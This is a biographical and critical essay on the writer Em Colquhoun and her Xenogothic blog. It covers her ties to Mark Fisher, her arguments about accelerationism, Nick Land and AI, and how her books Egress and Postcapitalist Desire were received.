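# Em Colquhoun (published as Matt Colquhoun), the writer of the Xenogothic blog

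## Who is Colquhoun, and how did a photographer come to write about Mark Fisher?

Em Colquhoun (born 1991) is a British writer and photographer from Hull. She is best known for her work on the cultural theorist Mark Fisher, who taught at Goldsmiths, University of London, while she studied there. Fisher died in January 2017, and her first book, *Egress* (2020), is about grief and community after his death. She then edited his last lectures as *Postcapitalist Desire* (2021) and wrote a history of self-portraiture, *Narcissus in Bloom* (2023). She has run the blog Xenogothic since October 2017. Much of it is about accelerationism, a family of theories that capitalism's transforming forces should, or will, go further rather than be resisted.

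Colquhoun published all three of her books with the London publisher Repeater under the name Matt Colquhoun, which older interviews and biographies also use. On her own site she now gives her name as Em (the surname sounds like "kuh-hoon") and her pronouns as she/they. She also says there that she is commissioning editor at the Canary, a left-wing British news site, and that she expects to finish a doctorate in philosophy at Newcastle University soon.

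People read Colquhoun partly because she was among those around Fisher at Goldsmiths. In an interview with Lahiteau (2024) for the Argentine magazine *Ñ*, she recalled that many readers of *Egress* did not recognise the Fisher she described. They knew his earlier books, but the people around him at Goldsmiths had seen his thinking develop since then. Steve Goodman, an old associate of Fisher's who records as Kode9, wrote in a blurb on Penguin Random House's *Egress* page that few had done as much to "channel, ruminate around and speculate beyond" Fisher. Blurbs are written as favours, but Goodman knew both Fisher and her blog.

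### From photographs to prose

Colquhoun graduated in 2013 with a BA in Photographic Art from the University of Wales, Newport, which merged into the University of South Wales that year. *Events, Podcasts, Talks, Radio, Etc* lists exhibitions at the Riverfront Theatre in Newport in 2012, while she was still a student, at the John Hansard Gallery in Southampton and the Boutographies festival in Montpellier in 2013, and in Tokyo in 2014. After her degree she was unemployed for eighteen months. She then worked as exhibitions officer at Ffotogallery in Cardiff, and later as exhibitions coordinator in London, at BAFTA, the British film and television academy, and at Anise Gallery. She photographed bands and festivals on the side, and shot the album art for William Doyle's *Your Wilderness Revisited* (2019).

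Colquhoun (2021) gives the fullest account of her move from photography to writing in *Encounters with Photography and Community*, a talk to photography students at her old university that she later put online. For her degree show, she had built a loose installation of photographs, objects, books and music, with no set viewing order. She wanted looking at photographs to involve as many senses as taking them did. The work got good marks, but she felt she had persuaded nobody that she was serious. It looked irreverent, while she thought of it as a discipline, almost a militant one, of affirming joy at a time when she had little of it. She could not explain this well, which she says is part of why she became a writer. She enrolled at Goldsmiths in 2016 mostly to write better and because she wanted to study philosophy.

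Colquhoun also brought a habit from photography to her writing. In *Thinking About Writing, Writing About Thinking*, she recalls the old rule that a photographer improves by taking pictures every day. Her early blogs had given her a reason to go out and take them. She stopped for a while, missed it badly, and after her master's degree applied the same rule to writing. She also had practical reasons to write, since the London gallery that employed her closed during the pandemic, she moved to Huddersfield, and writing was the one kind of work she could do from home.

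In a talk to students about what one can do with a photography degree, Colquhoun says she can draw a straight line from photography to her writing. Anyone giving such a talk is likely to find one, but her archive partly supports the claim. In 2021 she moved the contents of seven earlier blogs to xenogothic.com, leaving out posts she found too personal or too bad, and the index now runs back to 2007. By 2013, three years before she got to Goldsmiths, she was already publishing cultural criticism alongside posts of snow days and gig pictures. One essay from that year is about intersectionality in the visual albums of Beyoncé and the electronic musician Terre Thaemlitz.

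Many of Colquhoun's photographs from her student years show peculiar shop fronts, bad road signs and absurd design decisions. She later called this style "a sort of postmodern psychedelia". In 2012 she went looking for fog in Derbyshire for a series called *Maximum Fog*, and kept looking in continental Europe. Her music photographs from the same years include the songwriter Grouper playing in a Bristol church and several summers of the Beacons Festival in Yorkshire.

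Xenogothic includes photographs as well as writing. There are pictures of the Cornish and Suffolk coasts from 2019, a numbered series called "Winter Walks" that began in November 2020, and pictures of concerts and walks in the north-east from 2022. In 2024 the photography festival Ffoto Cymru put on an exhibition with the same title as her third book, *Narcissus in Bloom*. She told the students that philosophers tend to see her as a photographer who has overstepped, while photographers tend to see her as a fellow photographer who has lost her way.

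### Fisher's ideas, briefly

Fisher (1968–2017) completed his doctorate at Warwick in 1999. He had belonged to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or Ccru, a renegade group there that mixed philosophy with science fiction and dance music. In 2003 he started a blog, k-punk, which also became his online name. The Nation's *The Marxist Pop-Culture Theorist Who Influenced a Generation* describes the blog as a way back to the writing he had enjoyed before the PhD, and says several experimental musicians read it. In The Quietus' *‘We Have To Invent The Future’*, Goodman traces the K to several sources, including Kafka's Josef K and the German spelling of "cybernetics".

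"Capitalist realism", the title of Fisher's 2009 book, is the sense that no one can imagine an alternative to capitalism. Colquhoun's example for the photography students was the broken self-service checkout. People hear that capitalism is the best possible system, but the machines they use in shops fail over small problems. Fisher thought such failures were worth noticing because they show that people made the present order and could make it differently.

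The French philosopher Jacques Derrida coined "hauntology" as a pun on "ontology", the study of what exists. Niven (2017), in *Mark Fisher by Alex Niven + Exiting the Vampire Caste*, credits k-punk with helping to turn the word into a tool of cultural criticism. Fisher used it to describe culture haunted by futures that never arrived. One of his standard examples was the London producer Burial, whose tracks place fragments of 1990s rave under vinyl crackle, evoking memories of a future that rave had seemed to promise.

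Acid communism was Fisher's unfinished project. He wanted to recover the counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s for a politics beyond capitalism. Colquhoun told Lahiteau that the usual picture of that period, all harmless hippies and the Beatles, hides revolutionary movements that were gaining momentum before their opponents undermined or crushed them. Fisher valued consciousness raising, a practice feminists pioneered in those decades. One woman might say that she does all the housework and that her life is dull, another might say the same, and the group would begin to talk about patriarchy instead of individual husbands.

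Colquhoun found a small version of this in her own art school. In her second year, a housemate put on an exhibition to which anyone could send a single A4 picture, and hanging the pictures together revealed resemblances that the contributors had not known about. She also reads her student photographs through Fisher's *The Weird and the Eerie*, which defines the weird as a thing that does not belong where it is, and the eerie as something where there should be nothing, or nothing where there should be something. She offers this reading in hindsight, but it explains why a person who collected pictures of wrong-looking shop fronts might have taken to Fisher quickly.

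### The Goldsmiths year, 2016–17

Colquhoun began the MA in Contemporary Art Theory at Goldsmiths in autumn 2016 and overlapped with Fisher there for little more than a term. Fisher lectured in the Department of Visual Cultures and had devised a new module for that academic year, "Postcapitalist Desire", on whether people really want a world after capitalism. The module was part of Colquhoun's MA, according to *The Ghosts of Mark Fisher* (2021), RealClearBooks' excerpt from a New Statesman essay.

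In a first-hand account appended to the published lectures and quoted at length in Ebb Magazine's *Postcapitalist Desire*, Colquhoun says that Fisher gave five lectures, each at nine o'clock on a Monday morning, to a class of about twenty. According to the blog Torpedo the Ark, the fifth lecture was on 5 December 2016, and the subjects planned for weeks six to fifteen of the fifteen-week course, including accelerationism, were never taught. Fisher died by suicide on 13 January 2017, aged 48, before the sixth lecture could take place.

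It is unclear whether Colquhoun was enrolled on the "Postcapitalist Desire" course herself. In the alumni talk she calls Fisher a lecturer at Goldsmiths in her time there, and a passage from The Art Newspaper, reposted in *A teacher ‘who really gave a shit’* (Colquhoun, 2021), describes her and the textile artist Natasha Eves as students of Fisher's at the time of his death, but neither statement settles the question. She says she later transcribed the lectures from recordings, during the first lockdown of 2020.

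News of Fisher's death spread through the university over a weekend. On Monday, 16 January, students came to his classroom anyway. The class was two or three times its usual size and included undergraduates and people from other courses. Colquhoun describes them in the appendix as waiting for Fisher to walk in and admit to a hoax. They sat in silence for some time and then began to play music.

Huck's *Why we started a club night for our teacher, Mark Fisher* gives an account by other students, who had known him for longer, as undergraduates on his "Popular Modernism" module. They remember assemblies and meetings with senior management at which students demanded better support for students and staff. After one departmental meeting they held a wake in the college studios, with Fisher's mixes playing in one room and the television series *Sapphire & Steel* in the other. Friends of Colquhoun's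 painted a line from *Capitalist Realism* on a wall by the library, beginning "Emancipatory politics must always destroy the appearance of a 'natural order'". Pictures of the mural were shared around the world. The college held its own memorial gathering on 12 February.

In *An Interview with Matt Colquhoun*, she tells Morales and Calderón how all this changed her idea of a community. The students had shared rooms and seminars before, but the institution had arranged that. Grief led them to look after one another deliberately, and part of the sadness was realising they could have done so from the start.

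### The Fisher-Function and For k-punk

The students' and colleagues' most considered response was a public programme called The Fisher-Function, which ran at Goldsmiths for seven Thursday evenings from late April to 8 June 2017. In *The Fisher-Function*, Colquhoun (2017) names the organisers as herself, Lendl Barcelos, Ashiya Eastwood, Mahan Moalemi, Geelia Ronkina and Kodwo Eshun, a writer and theorist who had been Fisher's colleague. At each session, the group read one of Fisher's essays or listened to one of his mixes or audio works together, instead of hearing a lecture.

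The title came from a eulogy by the philosopher and publisher Robin Mackay, who asked what "the Fisher-Function" was and how others could keep it going. The phrase plays on Michel Foucault's "author function", the idea that the author readers construct from a body of work differs from the person who wrote it. Mackay assumed that something in Fisher's way of thinking could outlast him if other people took it up. Colquhoun had been writing a course essay on the French writer Georges Bataille, who thought community arises when people come out of themselves in grief or laughter, and she brought this idea to the sessions. She hoped the series would act like a hole in the wall of a building full of card readers and security patrols.

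Colquhoun led week six, on 1 June, and chose Fisher's doctoral thesis, *Flatline Constructs*. Her text for the evening survives as *Introduction to ‘Flatline Constructs’* (Colquhoun, 2017). The thesis describes a "Gothic flatline", a plane on which living and lifeless things no longer differ in kind. Fisher treats everything as "dead", including human beings, which reverses the common habit of attributing life to objects. Colquhoun asked what happens to such an argument when its author actually dies, and whether a group could think about death in a way that helped it move beyond private grief and a general feeling of capitalist doom. She began writing *Egress* the same year and continued with these questions in the book.

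The For k-punk club nights grew out of a dissatisfaction with lectures. In January 2018 Goldsmiths inaugurated an annual Mark Fisher Memorial Lecture, with Eshun as the first speaker. According to Huck, Eves and Colquhoun asked, "but what about the music?" They booked a London club for after the lecture, and Eshun was among the first to dance. Two more events followed that year, including a twelve-hour programme called "Consciousness Razing". The organisers kept the January nights free to attend, struggled to find funding, and felt guilty about how little they could pay the artists. By January 2019 members of the group were leaving London, some because they had no choice, and that month's party was also a reunion.

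In 2021 the Institute of Contemporary Arts hosted the night online, with nearly five hours of new work by musicians responding to the published lectures. The next year Mackay's press, Urbanomic, hosted the event away from Goldsmiths in support of striking staff. By 2023 the afterparty had replaced the lecture, and the Department of Visual Cultures was commissioning For k-punk to present the official memorial event, as Goldsmiths' *For k-punk* page records.

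Colquhoun finished her MA in 2017, the year of the reading sessions. On 10 October, four months after the last session, she published the first post on Xenogothic.

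## What is Xenogothic, and what has it argued about accelerationism, Nick Land and AI?

Xenogothic contains essays, reading notes, talks, music and film criticism, diaries and announcements. Colquhoun also goes by "XG" on the blog. The 2021 part of her index has separate headings for Fisher, the pandemic, Palestine, Hull, memes and NFTs, and blogging. In 2019 she offered readers twenty screenprinted back patches of the blog's logo and asked whether she was running a blog or a solo black metal project.

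Colquhoun's posts often start as replies to other people. In February 2021 she wrote about how much the early accelerationists owed to the French philosopher Alain Badiou. Two other bloggers, Ed Berger and Vincent Garton, responded, and she published four posts on the subject in five days. By the last of these Xenogothic posts (2021), the discussion had moved from 2008 to French books of the 1970s. She also turns long comments into posts, and adds dated updates to old posts when someone persuades her that she was wrong. She says she would probably have stopped blogging without the early encouragement of Amy Ireland, a writer on accelerationism who introduced her in 2017 to a circle that called itself Cave Twitter.

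The blog has also run reading groups, including one on Fisher's last lectures, and Colquhoun uses it to post podcasts such as *Buddies Without Organs* and *The K-Files*. In July 2020 she and the blogger James Ellis released a paid course of ten lectures on accelerationism, with Ellis covering the philosophy and Colquhoun the politics. Academics have begun to cite the posts. Wielgosz, writing in a Polish journal, treats Colquhoun as one of the main theorists of the unconditional strand of accelerationism, and says the strands are hard to tell apart because they developed on blogs and Twitter.

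Colquhoun explains the blog's name in *The Will to Deform*, an essay for a collection that the publisher Nero made with a streetwear company in January 2020. She treats the Gothic as a "prosthetic sensibility", a habit of adding to bodies which tests what they can do, from Frankenstein's creature to the make-up of 1980s Goths. She thinks the market has since turned Goth into a fixed and rather conservative look, and she uses "Xenogothic" for whatever in the Gothic still escapes it. One of her examples is a 2014 song by the musician Gazelle Twin, who snarls over the bleeps of supermarket self-service checkouts about biting the hand that feeds her.

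Colquhoun sees both the Gothic and accelerationism as being about modern people losing their sense of stability. In *A Gothic Line, Broken* (2019), she says accelerationism has what she calls a Dr Frankenstein problem, because people mistake the one who diagnoses the monster for the monster. Much of her writing on accelerationism tries to correct that mistake, with mixed success.

### Where accelerationism came from

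In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari suggested that the revolutionary course might be to "accelerate the process" of capitalism rather than withdraw from it. They meant deterritorialisation, the process by which capitalism breaks up settled customs, ranks and identities. Capitalism also rebuilds these in forms it can use, which they called reterritorialisation.

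Nick Land, who taught philosophy at Warwick in the 1990s and was the best-known figure in the Ccru, sided with the process against the people caught up in it. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he warns readers that they will probably be too slow to deal with the subject coherently. He contrasts accelerationism with a thermostat, which keeps a room at a steady temperature by correcting every change. Accelerationism concerns the opposite kind of system, in which each change drives the next.

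In the 2020 post *Cyberfeminist Beginnings, Cyberfeminist Ends*, Colquhoun reconstructs how the name "accelerationism" emerged on a handful of blogs during the 2008 financial crash. Badiou had described a "crisis of negation", in which the left could destroy old things but could not produce new ones. Alex Williams, then a blogger, agreed about the crisis but found Badiou's politics still too humanist. He also rejected hauntology as a retreat into childhood and into utopias that no one could now reach. He thought the crash might have exposed a weakness in capitalism that a harsher politics could exploit. The critic Benjamin Noys replied that this was the sort of thinking he had been calling accelerationism. Noys meant the word as a criticism, but Williams and then Fisher adopted it for themselves.

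Colquhoun writes in *Cute/Acc's Postmodern Princedoms* (2024) that the early accelerationist bloggers wanted to think about capitalism as something that passes through people without being for them. According to Xenogothic (2021), the first public event on accelerationism was a one-day symposium at Goldsmiths in 2010.

The strands separated in the following decade. Left-accelerationists, chiefly Williams and Nick Srnicek, wanted to direct technology towards socialist ends such as full automation and a universal basic income. Right-accelerationism formed around Land, who had taken up neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that began online. Unconditional accelerationism, or U/Acc, appeared on blogs between 2016 and 2018 and held that no one controls the process both camps claimed to steer.

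In *Nowhere Fast* (2023), Colquhoun calls accelerationism a "promiscuous" term and says that most people don't know what it claims, including many who call themselves accelerationists. She has put the most effort into rejecting the version in which people should speed capitalism up until it collapses. She prefers a definition from Fisher's 2014 essay "Postcapitalist Desire". Fisher thought capitalism had only half escaped feudalism, because it dissolved the old ranks and then rebuilt them as classes. He wanted to accelerate the dissolving, which capitalism begins and then has to obstruct.

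In *Anomalous Worlds*, a 2019 talk in Prague, she gives the example of a bank sponsoring a Pride march. Capitalism leaves its conservative supporters behind to gain a new market in queer people, but it includes them only as far as it must to sustain itself. An accelerationist of Fisher's kind looks for openings like this and tries to keep them open longer than capitalism would. This definition is much easier to defend than the popular one, but it is so broad that many socialists who have never heard of accelerationism could accept it.

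### Anti-praxis, and whether it means doing nothing

Colquhoun's first statement of the unconditional position is *Fragment on the Event of "Unconditional Acceleration"* (2018). Colquhoun argues there that when Deleuze and Guattari said "we" must accelerate the process, readers gave that "we" too much power, as if history would respond to anyone's will. Left and right then treated acceleration as an object they could point in a chosen direction. Colquhoun sees it as an event in Deleuze's sense, something that happens through people and makes them what they are. The option left to them is to make themselves "worthy of the process".

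That phrase adapts a line in Deleuze's *The Logic of Sense*, which draws on the Stoics and on Nietzsche's *amor fati*, the love of one's fate. A person cannot choose what happens to her, but she can take it up in a way that begins something new. Deleuze calls this becoming the "quasi-cause" of what is produced within us. He offered it as a rule for a person's life, and Colquhoun applies it to capitalism.

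U/Acc bloggers already called the political side of this "anti-praxis", "praxis" being the Marxist word for action guided by theory. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) had accepted the complaint that "U/ACC lacks praxis" in the sense the left usually means, but denied that U/Acc opposes acting in the world. Garton argued in an essay that the position could hardly mean "do nothing", since that would be just another answer, and the dullest, to the question of what is to be done. Garton's alternative was "Do what thou wilt", along with "Let go", which readers understandably still took to mean "do nothing".

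In *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020), Colquhoun admitted that her earlier fragment had not cleared things up. She now defined praxis as practice that an institution has approved, with the Leninist party as the model, and anti-praxis as practice without such approval. She bases her case for anti-praxis on an early essay by Deleuze about instincts and institutions. Marriage, for example, is an institution that satisfies sexual desire, but desire has outgrown it, and over the last century people found many other ways to live together. Colquhoun doubts that a set of praxes lay behind this change. People followed their instincts and the institution had to adapt. She suggests that political desires might outgrow capitalism in the same way, provided that parties and movements do not decide in advance what those desires may be.

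The other half of the argument concerns control. Colquhoun quotes Fisher's last lectures, in which he compared the economy to the weather. The 2008 crash was entirely human-made, yet nobody, including bankers, could will it away. She concludes that capital is indifferent to everyone, and that admitting this frees people to consider options they had ruled out, rather than giving them a reason to do nothing.

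The comparison fits the 2008 crash better than its aftermath. No one could wish the losses away, but governments chose to rescue the banks, and Colquhoun's own account of 2008 depends on those rescues. People with enough money or legal power may still influence something that no one fully controls. The history of marriage is also a problem for her argument, since campaigners fought for decades over divorce and same-sex unions, often with exactly the kind of programme she says was missing.

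Her reply does succeed against the literal charge, though. She calls institutional critique an important and productive praxis in particular settings, and she recommends the political theorist Jodi Dean's work on a new kind of party. But she objects to the belief that actions on this scale add up to a plan for capitalism as a whole. In 2019 she had compared asking for an accelerationist praxis to asking for a praxis of gravity, which one can understand but which isn't a tool for doing anything.

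The day before the Prague talk, Colquhoun joined the march in London for a second Brexit referendum and stood in Parliament Square for three hours. She left after hearing Michael Heseltine, a former minister under Margaret Thatcher, credit Thatcher and Churchill with the European project. She told the Prague audience that she had never felt more complicit in neoliberalism.

The philosopher Ray Brassier raised a harder objection when he criticised Land's thought at the 2010 symposium. He argued that people who have tactics but no strategy will end up working for someone who has a strategy. When a reader put this to Colquhoun in 2019, she answered that accelerationism is an attempt to understand a complex system and offers no strategy, though people should still think about strategy. Her answer is consistent, but it does not resolve his objection. If the theory gives no way to judge which openings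 are worth widening, or who is likely to come through them, those judgements have to come from some other politics, which in Colquhoun's case is a fairly recognisable socialism.

Noys made a different complaint in a 2021 lecture, that accelerationists and others picture the present as stagnant and abandon it for a lost past or a better future. Colquhoun conceded some points in her second post on the lecture, but still thought Noys had overlooked Williams's early posts, which called on people to make decisions in the situation they were in.

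### Land, patchwork and Christchurch

Patchwork is the idea of replacing nation states with many small, differing polities. Land took it from Curtis Yarvin, a neoreactionary writer who used the pen name Mencius Moldbug. Colquhoun wrote about it through 2018, and critics told her that such a world would fill up with ethnostates. In the Prague talk, she answered them using Land's distinction between two factions of neoreaction. The inner faction wants a guarded identity and firm borders, while the outer one defines itself by what it leaves. Colquhoun said that she was not a neoreactionary but that the left needed the same distinction. She placed left-accelerationism and the European Union on the inner side, because each still required a core identity of its members.

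Her own version of patchwork is closer to an ethics than a constitution. She borrows Bataille's idea that people communicate only by putting their own completeness at risk, and asks states to do the same. She declared that any project for stronger borders, whiteness or patriarchy was "no project of ours". The disavowal is sincere, but it leaves open what would stop a small polity from choosing all three once it had broken away. By December 2023 she was defending the patchwork posts only as a wholehearted and perhaps naive attempt to answer a question Fisher had drawn from Land: where is the left that can celebrate the break-up of existing societies instead of mourning it?

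Colquhoun had given the Prague talk nine days after a white supremacist murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The killer's manifesto used the word "accelerationism", and press reports soon defined it as the use of violence to bring down Western states. In *Accelerationism and the Christchurch Shooter* (2019), Colquhoun attacked this definition and the Southern Poverty Law Center, the American monitoring group behind it. She argued that the killer wanted to intensify social change only in order to stop it, whereas the accelerationism she knew looked for a way out of that circle. She also feared that commentators would now treat any call for radical change as extremism.

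Her account of the history of the word "accelerationism" had good support. Noys, who had no reason to be generous, wrote on Facebook that he had spent a long time explaining to a journalist that the manifesto and the philosophy were different. But people who knew Colquhoun objected to the post's tone, reading it as a defence of the killer, or at least as more concerned with a word than with the dead. In a later update she accepted that she had written for a small circle of converts, and that her defiance of the press now sounded to her a little like Donald Trump's. She also conceded that the call on extremist message boards to "exacerbate schism" was in line with some of Land's recent writing, though she said he had never advocated violence.

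By the end of 2021 the argument had become more civil. Some extremism researchers wrote to Colquhoun, and in *Accelerationism and Ideological Breakdown* she says she was pleasantly surprised that many people seemed to have heard the accelerationists' protests and wanted to do things differently. One of the researchers, Brian Hughes, told her he thought the philosophical accelerationists were generally right in their diagnosis and wrong in their prescription.

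Colquhoun says much the same about Land. She adopts his view of capitalism as an inhuman process that remakes the people inside it. In a January 2020 post, she also endorsed his question of how to tolerate more chaos instead of suppressing it, and said the left was badly equipped to do so. But she disagrees with him about what follows. Land admired capitalism and accepted the claim that it has a monopoly on desire, which made wanting things incompatible with wanting communism. By her account, the bloggers of 2008 took his analysis of capitalism seriously because they found it accurate, but they fundamentally disagreed with his conclusions and wanted to help the left prove him wrong.

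She also doubts that Land stayed faithful to his own theory. In the cyberfeminist post she suggests that his later cultural conservatism slows the process he claims to favour. She accuses him of absorbing other people's ideas much as capital does, citing "horrorism", a term now associated with Land that Williams had used before him. In January 2021 she wrote a post about Land's trajectory, "Junk Capital". His politics have since moved a long way from the fringe. e-flux's *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* credits him with giving the neoreactionary movement a philosophical depth its other writers could not, and argues that the November 2024 US election brought the movement's ideas into the White House through the vice president, J. D. Vance.

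### AI, from Grimes to effective accelerationism

*AI is Good Actually*, Colquhoun's fullest statement on AI, began with a joke on Twitter. In June 2021 the musician Grimes, then Elon Musk's partner, said in a TikTok video that AI was "the fastest path to communism", and self-described communists laughed at her. Colquhoun replied by defending the remark, using *Intelligence and Spirit*, a book by the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani.

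For Negarestani, intelligence means acting on what one understands and thereby coming to understand more. A mind that mistook its present understanding for the whole of reality would not be intelligent. Colquhoun saw capitalist realism as this kind of closed thinking, and thought communists suffered from it too, since they were sure what ought to happen and could not imagine what else might. A real artificial intelligence would end it by showing that there are other ways to think. She cited Marx and Engels, who called communism the "real movement" that abolishes the present state of things, not an ideal to which reality must conform. People who judge each invention against a finished picture of communism will therefore always be disappointed.

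She did not think the machines of the day met Negarestani's standard. She considered DeepDream, a Google program known for filling photographs with dogs' faces, an interesting failure. It turned anything new into what it had been trained to recognise, and she called the result "artificial dementia". She similarly saw frightening films about AI as evidence of how little their makers could imagine.

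The post criticizes the reflexive mockery of Grimes's remark well. The remark was ordinary enough for a Marxist, and most of the mockery was about her boyfriend, Musk. But Colquhoun goes from "AI could widen what people can imagine" to "AI could lead to communism" without saying much about who would own the AI. She touches on this only briefly, when she separates what Musk ought to do from what Grimes thinks can be done. She also complained of cynicism about NFTs, tradeable certificates for digital art, an example that looks much weaker now.

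Colquhoun returned to the subject in 2023 with the post "ChatGPT Wrote This Blogpost" in March and the essay "Digital Demonology" in the Walker Art Center's online magazine in June. That autumn the investor Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In it he argues that technology and free markets have been the main source of human welfare, that AI can help solve problems in almost every field, and that slowing AI down will cause deaths it could have prevented. Its readers included supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that two pseudonymous Twitter users had started in 2022 to push for faster AI development.

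Colquhoun discussed the manifesto for ninety minutes on the podcast *Acid Horizon* that December, and posted the recording with a note titled *Effective Accelerationism*. "E/acc is rubbish, of course," she wrote, calling it a rebranding of market optimism for the age of AI. Her main evidence was a tweet by Garry Tan, a technology executive. Tan had objected to a video that grouped e/acc with older accelerationisms, and described himself as a moderate Democrat who wanted as much abundance as possible for everyone. Colquhoun found this very funny because many older accelerationists had seen e/acc as centrist from the start, and Tan, a supporter, was now admitting it.

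The art theorist Simon O'Sullivan had observed almost a decade earlier that accelerationists struggled to say how their idea of progress differed from capitalist development. Colquhoun argued that e/acc's supporters have no such difficulty, because they see no difference and do not want one. She remained an accelerationist herself, and saw the word "accelerationism" as one recent name for revolutionary feeling.

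This explains why Colquhoun defended Grimes but dismissed Andreessen. In both posts she asks whether a technology might lead out of capitalism, and she is hopeful in 2021 because Grimes wanted a way out and scornful in 2023 because e/acc does not. Her criticism of e/acc will mainly persuade readers who already want a way out of capitalism. Tan would probably accept her description of him and not take it as a criticism, and her note does not examine whether faster AI would bring the abundance he hopes for.

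## What do the three Repeater books argue, and how were they received?

Colquhoun's first book, *Egress: On Mourning, Melancholy and Mark Fisher*, came out on 10 March 2020 and was the first book about Fisher's work. She found "egress", an old word for a way out, in Fisher's *The Weird and the Eerie*, where, according to Penguin Random House's page for the ebook, it describes how characters in weird fiction escape their present circumstances. In *Boycott Watkins Media*, Colquhoun (2025) recalls launching the book with Eshun at the Institute of Contemporary Arts on the evening of publication, after wondering whether to go ahead with a lockdown coming.

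### Egress

The book grew out of Colquhoun's master's thesis, according to PopMatters' *‘Egress’ Mourns and Celebrates the Life and Work of Theorist Mark Fisher*. It also shares a good deal with the blog, where in 2019 she posted about three of the book's subjects: the French writer Maurice Blanchot, the musician Mount Eerie and the television series *Westworld*. She moves between memoir, philosophy and pop culture, starting from her own experience and trying to turn it into something other people can use. Fisher had recommended this approach, because he thought the most productive way to read the slogan "the personal is political" was that the personal is impersonal.

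The argument starts from Freud's distinction between mourning and melancholia, which Geoff Shullenberger explains in Athwart's *On Matt Colquhoun's Egress and Mark Fisher*. A mourner slowly withdraws her attachment from what she has lost, while a melancholic stays attached to it. After the Cold War, writers on the left applied the distinction to themselves, since they had lost the prospect of revolution. The political theorist Wendy Brown thought melancholia was holding the left back, while the historian Enzo Traverso thought melancholia had political possibilities. Fisher was closer to Traverso, because he thought people who refuse to give up a lost future also refuse to accept the present as the only reality. Colquhoun agrees, and applies the idea to the loss of Fisher himself.

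She connects grief to politics through the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who used "the Real" for whatever a society's picture of reality has to leave out. Fisher's examples under capitalism were mental illness and climate catastrophe. Colquhoun argues that after Fisher's death, the people around him similarly found their ordinary routines suddenly strange and noticed that they could live differently. She uses Bataille and Blanchot to describe the "strangely hopeful communities" that can form this way, and her main example is the mourners at Goldsmiths.

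Colquhoun also wanted to change how people read Fisher. In *Badiou's Platonic Exit*, written for the first anniversary of *Egress*, she complains that people had come to see his work as they see Mark Rothko's paintings, finding the suicide in everything and missing the colour and humour. She argues in *Egress* that his writing about depression was not itself depressive. She asks why it stopped working for him, but leaves the question open. She also gives the Ccru and accelerationism a large place in his thought. In a Tribune review that Colquhoun (2020) excerpted in *Mark Fisher Beyond the Cliché*, Dan Barrow wrote that few contemporary thinkers had so badly needed defending from their admirers, and he called the book a much-needed corrective.

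Shullenberger liked the chapters on television, but he doubted that "egress" could do the political work Colquhoun wanted from it. The economist Albert Hirschman had distinguished between leaving a failing institution ("exit") and trying to change it ("voice"). Politics is mostly voice. Land's version of exit is at least consistent, since he gives up on politics and expects capital to escape human control and carry people along with it. Fisher and Colquhoun want people to get out together, which requires people to persuade one another.

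Colquhoun points out that the iPhone changed people's habits and desires in about ten years, and suggests that "we" could surely change them again, this time for socialism. Shullenberger asks who this "we" is. It can only be the collective that the change is supposed to produce, so the argument is circular. He is right about the iPhone, because a company with money and a plan designed it without asking anyone. His objection is weaker against the chapters on grief, where the shared loss came first and nobody planned the community that followed. But those mourners already had a college and a teacher in common, so it is hard to generalize from them to a whole society.

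PopMatters gave *Egress* six out of ten. Its reviewer, a long-time reader of Fisher, believed Colquhoun's account of the aftermath of Fisher's death but lost sight of Fisher among so many French philosophers. He disliked the jumps from high theory to seeing Aphex Twin on a music channel, and found the treatment of Land and of Blanchot's far-right youth too generous. Colquhoun answered such criticism in Jordan's interview *A subject cut into pieces* (2022). She cited Deleuze's remark that when someone you admire dies, you sometimes need to draw their picture, and that the lines are your own. She said she had meant *Egress* as that kind of portrait, not an impersonation.

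That is a good defence of the digressions, though not of the prose. James Baxter, reviewing *Egress* for Entropy, was glad that Colquhoun had looked for new case studies instead of writing an academic biography. Colquhoun (2020), in *Egress in EntropyMag*, thanked him for seeing the benefits of the book's "slippery meanderings" and accepted that they might make it harder to read than Fisher's own books. By the fifth anniversary, she also regretted its many typos. The book was by then more or less out of print, and she wanted to add an afterword on the circumstances in which she wrote it.

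The Argentine press Caja Negra published Matheus Calderón Torres's Spanish translation, *Egreso*, in December 2021. Colquhoun's page for the book quotes many Spanish-language reviews. Tamara Tenenbaum admired Colquhoun's courage in asking what Fisher's suicide means for reading him now. In Clarín, Federico Romani called the book a celebration of Fisher's thought, but saw in it a slight relapse into the fatalism Fisher had diagnosed in others.

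### The letter to The Wire

Emily Pothast reviewed *Egress* for The Wire, a British music magazine, in May 2020, alongside Macon Holt's *Pop Music and Hip Ennui*. Colquhoun was angry enough to write to the editors, who printed her letter in the June issue. She tells the story in *Egress and the Vampire Castle* (2020). Her main complaint was that Pothast had used both books as an excuse to attack a seven-year-old essay.

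In the essay, "Exiting the Vampire Castle", Fisher accused part of the left of using Twitter for moral denunciation at the expense of solidarity and class politics. Pothast described it as a "wholesale dismissal of feminism and critical race studies". Colquhoun replied that Fisher's target was bad faith, not women or minorities. The review's last line was about the solidarity Fisher had dreamed of and could not achieve alone. Colquhoun objected to this too, because the people around him had gone on organising after he died. Pothast emailed to say that she had enjoyed *Egress* and had meant the ending kindly. Colquhoun could not read it that way, but she blamed the editors more than Pothast.

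Her best evidence is a later essay, "No Romance Without Finance", in which Fisher took feminist consciousness raising as a model for the whole left. This makes it hard to call him an enemy of feminism, but it does not show that the 2013 essay, which Colquhoun herself calls "undeniably controversial", was fair to the people it criticised. The letter is less persuasive when she hints that people who disliked Fisher in life may not think he deserves better. In the commentary she added when she posted it online, she complains that critics judge his ideas by his quarrels, but she does much the same when she links their criticism to their dislike of him.

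### Postcapitalist Desire

Colquhoun started work on Fisher's lectures a few weeks after *Egress* came out, and announced *Postcapitalist Desire: The Final Lectures of Mark Fisher* on 8 September 2020. The book let readers check her account of Fisher against his own words. Penguin Random House, the distributor, lists one edition as published on 22 September 2020 and the hardback on 12 January 2021. The Battleground reviewed the book on 2 October 2020 in *Mark Fisher Lives*.

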